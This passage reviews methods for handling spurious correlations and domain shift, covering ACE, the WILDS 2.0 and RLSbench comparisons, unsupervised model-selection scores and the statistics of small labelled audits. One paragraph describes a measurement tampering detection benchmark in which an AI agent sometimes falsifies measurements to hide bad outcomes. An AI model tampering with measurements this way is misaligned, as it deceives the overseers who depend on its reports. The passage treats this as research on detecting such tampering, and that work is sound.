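Tests on six fully correlated datasets fit this reasoning. With a 10% bound, ACE did best when the rules disagreed on 10% of the target data. With a 50% bound, it did best when they disagreed on half or more, and did poorly when they disagreed on less.

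ACE can also handle a few exceptions in the training set. On the ordinary Waterbirds dataset, ACE with the 50% bound reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.9%, compared with 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for ordinary training. ACE's other head classified backgrounds with 90.7% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for DivDis, so ACE separated the two features more cleanly. However, the researchers used test labels to match heads to features.

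Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to measurement tampering detection, a task in AI oversight. A language model learns to predict whether an outcome is good, using trusted examples in which the measurements are always accurate. In the unlabelled data, an AI agent has sometimes tampered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. "The outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" fit the trusted examples equally well, just as shape and colour fit the fully correlated digits.

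About 10% of the untrusted examples were fakes, so the researchers used the 10% bound. They allowed disagreement in one direction only, because in this benchmark the agent never tampers when the outcome is good. On one of two tasks, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method at telling real successes from fake ones. On the other, it beat DivDis and most existing methods, but not the best one. Unlike the existing methods, ACE did not use the measurements from the untrusted data. The untrusted examples were harder than the trusted ones, so the heads could disagree based on difficulty, which is irrelevant to whether a success is real.

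### Other information that can settle the choice

Several labelled datasets can replace target labels if the shortcut behaves differently in each. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) measures this difference with a number γ. Even unlimited data may not identify the right rule if γ is zero, but the rule can be recovered if the datasets vary in enough different ways. In one setting, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ², so doubling γ cuts it to a quarter. A few very different datasets can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

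What a model learned in pre-training can also help to choose among the rules. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers language models that pick up an unwanted trait, such as a persona, while learning a new task. It assumes that the trait and the task were unrelated in the pre-training data. The model then gives a low probability to the two appearing together, so when they do, they produce an unusually large training signal. The method uses this signal to find the trait without labels. The assumption would fail for a biased training set of cows on grass, because cows and grass also appear together in ordinary photographs.

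## Benchmark results and the problem of choosing settings without target labels

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own new methods on datasets they chose. Comparisons that run many methods under one protocol give less favourable results. They also raise the practical problem of how to choose each method's settings, since the obvious way requires target labels.

### Eight realistic tasks

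Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight existing datasets. The result, WILDS 2.0, covers changes that occur in practice, such as a new hospital, new camera locations or later satellite images. They tested three families of methods:

- **Matching representations.** Besides domain-adversarial training, they tested CORAL, which matches only the averages and covariances of the representations.
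- **Self-training.** They tested plain pseudo-labelling, FixMatch, and Noisy Student, which trains each student to completion before it computes new pseudo-labels.
- **Pre-training.** The network first learns from the unlabelled data alone, by contrastive learning for images or by filling in hidden words for text.

The table leaves out domain-adversarial training because an earlier table gave its results on five of these tasks. The column for frequent pseudo-labels gives FixMatch results where FixMatch was run and plain pseudo-labelling results elsewhere. A dash means the combination was not run.

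| Task and measure | Ordinary | CORAL | Frequent pseudo-labels | Noisy Student | Pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours (Camelyon17), accuracy | 82.0% | 77.9% | 71.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Land use (FMoW), worst-region accuracy | 34.8% | 34.1% | 32.1% | 37.8% | 36.3% |
| Animals in camera traps, F1 score | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Wealth from satellites, correlation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
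| Finding wheat heads, accuracy | 50.5% | – | 42.7% | 49.3% | – |
| Properties of molecules, average precision | 28.3 | 26.6 | 19.7 | 27.5 | – |
| Toxic comments, worst-group accuracy | 66.6% | – | 66.9% | – | 65.7% |
| Product reviews, accuracy for the 10th-percentile user | 54.2% | 53.3% | 52.3% | – | 53.9% |

Only Camelyon17 and FMoW show clear gains, and only for Noisy Student and pre-training. On Camelyon17, randomly altering the labelled images alone raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%. On FMoW, a model trained with the true labels of the "unlabelled" images reached 58.7%, and the best method without those labels achieved about an eighth of the accuracy gain they provided.

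Faulty implementations probably don't explain these results. When Sagawa and colleagues ran the same code on a standard test of transfer from photographs to sketches, every method except CORAL beat ordinary training. Success on a change of image style is apparently a poor predictor of success on a change of hospital or country. Many of the methods also depend on altered copies of an input that keep its label, and nobody can make these as well for molecules or sentences as for images. For the camera traps, the unlabelled images came from cameras other than the target ones.

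FixMatch and Noisy Student differ mainly in how often they refresh the pseudo-labels. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that constant refreshing from the start of training does harm, but Chen and colleagues had found frequent refreshing helpful. The best schedule may therefore depend on how good the first pseudo-labels are.

### When the class mix changes as well

Most adaptation benchmarks keep the class proportions nearly the same in the training and target data. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) varies them by resampling the target data of 14 image, text and tabular datasets to random class proportions. In these datasets, the classes already look somewhat different in the target data. The paper compares 13 methods on the resulting 560 pairs of training and target data.

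The smaller the parameter α, the further the random class proportions tend to stray from the original ones. For two equally common classes, each class's share has a standard deviation of 0.5/√(α + 1). The table shows the pattern for images.

| α | Standard deviation of a 50% share | Methods without correction | Effect of two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added skew | 0 points | Often better than ordinary training | Under 0.5 points |
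| 10 | 15 points | Little affected | Small |
| 3 | 25 points | Little affected | Improvement |
| 1 | 35 points | Often worse than ordinary training | Improvement, often 2 to 10 points |
| 0.5 | 41 points | Often worse, except Noisy Student | Improvement, often 2 to 10 points |

The failures were not limited to methods that match representations, for which theory predicts them. Self-training and test-time adaptation failed too. The two corrections work with almost any method:

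1. Sample the training data so that every class is equally common.
2. Before each pass over the data, label the target inputs with the current model, and sample them so that every predicted class is equally common.
3. Run one pass of the chosen method on the two balanced samples, then repeat from step 2.
4. After training, estimate the target class proportions with a label-shift estimator and reweight the model's probabilities accordingly.

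Suppose the target data are 80% cats and 20% dogs, and the current model labels 90% of each correctly. It labels 74% of the images as cats, and 97% of those are cats. Of the images it labels as dogs, 31% are cats. Drawing equally from both predicted classes gives a sample with 64% cats. This removes about half of the imbalance relative to the intended 50%, and the sample gets closer to balanced as the model improves. Step 4 then restores the real proportions, which the balanced training removed.

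The estimator in step 4 assumes that each class looks the same in both datasets, which is false here by design. Reweighting still helped when the skew was large, but it slightly harmed Noisy Student and the test-time methods when there was little or no skew.

No method did best on all types of data. FixMatch with both corrections did best on images, ordinary training with reweighting did best on text, and a corrected form of domain-adversarial training did best on tables. For toxic comments, reweighting an ordinary model raised average accuracy from 86.8% to 89.1%, about as much as any adaptation method achieved. Methods designed for a changing class mix did worse than these generic corrections. Under severe skew, the importance-weighted matching of Tachet des Combes and colleagues often did worse than ordinary training. Garg and colleagues suggest that this is because example weights have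 little effect on large networks trained for many passes, while resampling changes the data they are trained on.

On Camelyon17, domain-adversarial training lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 68.4% in WILDS 2.0 but raised it from 77.0% to 86.7% in RLSbench. The two teams tuned differently and averaged over different hospitals, and both WILDS 2.0 accuracies had standard deviations of seven to nine points across runs. A method's rank on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence, even from a careful study.

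### Very few target inputs from a missing group

RLSbench changes how common the classes are but does not deliberately tie an attribute to the label. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested adaptation on Waterbirds, CelebA and a two-digit version of Coloured MNIST. They removed the smallest group from each training set and used it as the whole target. The unlabelled target sets therefore contained only 56 waterbirds on land, 1,387 blond men and 2,998 green zeros.

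| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| CORAL | 50.9% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Pseudo-labelling (ATDOC) | 47.3% | 31.8% | 3.1% |
| Invariant consistency learning (ICON) | 54.2% | 31.1% | 4.4% |
| New method | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| New method, tuned without target labels | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |
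| Worst-group training with labelled target data | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

All nine existing adaptation methods in the comparison did worse than ordinary training on CelebA, and five of them did worse on Waterbirds.

This is partly because the test was designed with a single class in each target, the most extreme label skew possible. About 22% of the birds in the Waterbirds training set are waterbirds, so, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs, perfect matching would make an otherwise accurate classifier label only about 22% of the target birds "waterbird".

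The new method draws ten random subsamples of the training data and fits a simple classifier to each, using one shared representation. It uses a weighted mixture of their predictions as soft pseudo-labels for the target inputs, rather than matching distributions. Training shifts the weights towards the classifiers that the final model fits worst, and moves the target representations a short distance in a direction that raises the loss. The final model learns to do well despite both changes, so it depends less on any single set of pseudo-labels or on the particular 56 birds available.

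The method's large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are hard to interpret because the comparison reports accuracy only on the target group. On Waterbirds, a model that labelled every bird "waterbird" would score 100%. Kim and colleagues also chose most settings using ten labelled target examples per class. Here those examples all belong to one class, so they favour models that predict it often. Even this method failed on the coloured digits, where only real labels for the target images made a large difference.

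### A few labels compared with elaborate feedback

Zhang, Xu and Agrawal (2026), in *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat*, studied how to use a small number of target labels in object detection, where a model finds and names the objects in street scenes. They started from four self-training methods that adapt a detector from clear weather to fog, and labelled a random 5% of the foggy images. The simplest way to use these labels is to add the labelled images as ordinary training examples and leave the self-training unchanged.

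They compared this with ten additions that also use the labels to steer the self-training. Some set a confidence threshold for each class so that its pseudo-labels reach a required precision. Others learn to recover objects that the teacher missed, or remove the part of a pseudo-label's training signal that opposes the signal from the true labels. The table gives average precision, a measure of detection quality. The unadapted detector scored 32.6, and one trained on all target labels scored 62.5.

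| Self-training method | No target labels | 5% labelled, simple use | Best addition | Worst addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | 46.5 | 52.9 | +3.7 | −2.3 |
| LPU | 48.7 | 53.4 | +2.6 | −6.9 |
| LPLD | 47.0 | 55.3 | +0.5 | −7.1 |
| DDT | 53.7 | 58.7 | +0.5 | −5.3 |

The simple use helped in every test, by 1.7 to 18.3 points across two detectors, two target settings and several label budgets. Each of the four methods had a different best addition, so a developer could not have known in advance which to use. Recovering missed objects was especially risky. With DDT, it cut precision on trains from 49.4 to 20.4.

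The additions were less useful when more labels were available. With DDT, simply using 1%, 5% and 10% of the labels gave scores of 55.4, 58.7 and 59.9, and the additions changed these by an average of +0.1, −0.9 and −0.8 points. Fog is not a spurious feature. Zhang and colleagues also always kept self-training running alongside the labels, so their result does not show that labels can replace self-training.

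### What the selection scores measure

Every method in these comparisons has settings, such as the strength of an adversary, a confidence threshold or the number of training steps. According to *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), most papers choose the final model by its accuracy on target labels, which are assumed to be unavailable to the method. Without those labels, developers can choose using held-out training data or an unsupervised score. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compared several such scores and found a clear performance gap between models selected with them and models selected with target labels.

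The coloured digits show how the scores can go wrong. Suppose two candidate models are trained on the skewed training set, where colour agrees with the digit 95% of the time. The first classifies by colour and is certain of every answer. The second classifies by shape. It is certain and correct on about 80% of the digits, and assigns 50% probability to each class on the rest, which are scrawls. In the target data, all four combinations of digit and colour are equally common.

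| Score | How it works | Colour model | Shape model | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-source accuracy | Tests on held-out training data | 95% | 90% | Colour |
| Prediction entropy | Measures uncertainty on target inputs (lower is better) | 0 | 0.14 | Colour |
| InfoMax | Subtracts that uncertainty from the entropy of the average prediction | 0.69 | 0.55 | Colour |
| Circular validation | Trains a new model on the predicted target labels and tests it on the training labels | 95% | 90% | Colour |
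| Importance weighting | Weights held-out training examples to resemble the target inputs | 50% | 90% | Shape |
| True target accuracy | Needs target labels | 50% | 90% | Shape |

Training-source accuracy favours the colour model because the held-out data have the same bias as the training data. Prediction entropy favours any model that is certain, regardless of why it is certain. InfoMax does guard against a model that labels every digit "2" with certainty. Such a model has a perfect prediction entropy of zero, but its average prediction also has zero entropy, so its InfoMax score is zero, the lowest possible. The colour model still scores well on InfoMax because it splits the target digits evenly. It also passes circular validation, which tests whether a rule works in both directions.

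Importance weighting succeeds because the skewed training set contains some green 2s and purple 4s. Green 2s make up 3% of the training data and 25% of the target data, so each gets a weight of 8.3, and each purple 4 gets 12.5. Among 1,000 held-out images, the 50 green 2s and purple 4s then carry half the total weight, which makes the score noisy. The fully correlated training set has no such digits to weight, and the colour rule scores 100%.

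The weights must also reflect the differences that matter. Deep embedded validation, a variant that reduces the noise, computes them from the candidate model's own representation. If the colour model's representation contains only colour, a green 2 and a green 4 have the same representation. The weights can then correct only the overall share of purple digits, and the colour model scores about 95% again.

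### How large the selection gap is

In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance is lost on medical images when models are chosen without target labels. They trained more than 80,000 models with ten adaptation methods, for eleven changes of hospital, patient group or scanner type, and ranked the models with 13 scores that don't need those labels.

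The best available model reached 84.5% balanced accuracy on average across the eleven cases. Selecting a model with the most effective score for each case gave an accuracy 6.4 points lower, and identifying that score required target labels. This gap is probably somewhat overstated. For the brain scans, Xiong and colleagues picked the best of more than a thousand models on about 100 target scans and reported its accuracy on the same scans, so part of its lead is luck.

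No single score was reliable in every case. On one pair of eye-imaging datasets, a score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with true accuracy among models from one method and −0.42 among models from another. Choosing between methods was also harder than choosing settings within one. On one set of brain scans, training-source accuracy ranked the models of a single method fairly well (0.57), but its correlation with true accuracy was close to zero (−0.04) across the pooled leading models of all methods.

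Poor model selection can make adaptation look harmful. On the same brain scans, the unadapted model selected by InfoMax had 84.2% accuracy, while the model it selected from one adaptation method had 76.2%. The best model from that method reached 89.9%.

In RLSbench, deciding when to stop training by accuracy on the source data instead of the target data lowered target accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data. The drop was larger when the source and target class proportions differed more.

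Xiong and colleagues tried averaging the predictions of the models selected by all the scores. This reached 78.0%, close to the 78.2% of the best single score, and didn't require knowing which score was best. But in one chest X-ray case the average included poor models and fell to 55.1%, about 20 points below the best score's choice. They also tried labelling a few target images and picking the model that did best on them. This reached 74.8% with 5 brain scans, or 1% of the images in other cases, and 79.5% with 25 scans or 5%. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026), by the same team, uses each of several scores to pick a model from every method, then chooses a method and its settings based on agreement among those models. This did better than the individual scores on seven brain and chest tasks.

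### What a small labelled audit can detect

Labelled target examples can also serve as an audit, a check on the finished model. Suppose that a team labels 200 random target images and that a rare group makes up 5% of the target data. The audit then contains about 10 images from that group. Say the model classifies 186 of the 200 correctly, including 6 of the 10. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy, the Wilson interval, is

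[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the observed accuracy, n is the number of images and z is 1.96. For all 200 images, p̂ is 0.93 and the interval runs from 89% to 96%. For the rare group, p̂ is 0.6 and n is 10, so the centre is (0.6 + 0.192) / 1.384 = 0.57 and the margin is 0.26. The interval runs from 31% to 83%. The same labels that settle the average accuracy leave it open whether the model fails on most of the rare group or handles it fairly well.

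The next table shows how many labels a narrower interval requires if the observed accuracy stays at 60%. The last column uses the 0.85% share of blond men in the CelebA training set.

| Images from the rare group | 95% interval | Random labels needed, group is 5% | Random labels needed, group is 0.85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% to 83% | 200 | About 1,200 |
| 50 | 46% to 72% | 1,000 | About 5,900 |
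| 100 | 50% to 69% | 2,000 | About 11,700 |
| 400 | 55% to 65% | 8,000 | About 47,000 |

A small audit is much better at detecting a complete shortcut. If the model gets all 10 rare images wrong, the interval for its accuracy on them runs from 0% to 28%, which is enough to reject the model for most purposes. But a random audit can miss a group altogether. If a group makes up 1% of the target data, a random sample of 200 images has a 13% chance of including none of it.

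If the attribute is already on record, as a patient's sex usually is, the team can draw more images from the relevant patients and label those. Picking images by the model's own predictions would bias the result. For example, an audit of the men that a model classifies as blond would leave out every blond man it had misclassified.

Using the same labels to choose a model and to report its accuracy is also misleading. Suppose that 20 candidate models each classify 60% of a rare group correctly and make independent errors. If they are tested on 10 labelled images from that group, there is a 61% chance that at least one scores 90% or more. The selected model's accuracy should therefore be measured on labelled images that were not used to choose it.

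The same labels could also be used for training. In *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, which introduced deep embedded validation, You, Wang and colleagues (2019) question using labelled target data for selection, since training on it often gives better results. Zhang and colleagues' experiments support that view, but a model's accuracy on examples it trained on is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. A team with 300 labels might train on 100 and keep 200 for the audit, accepting a slightly weaker model to be able to check whether it works.
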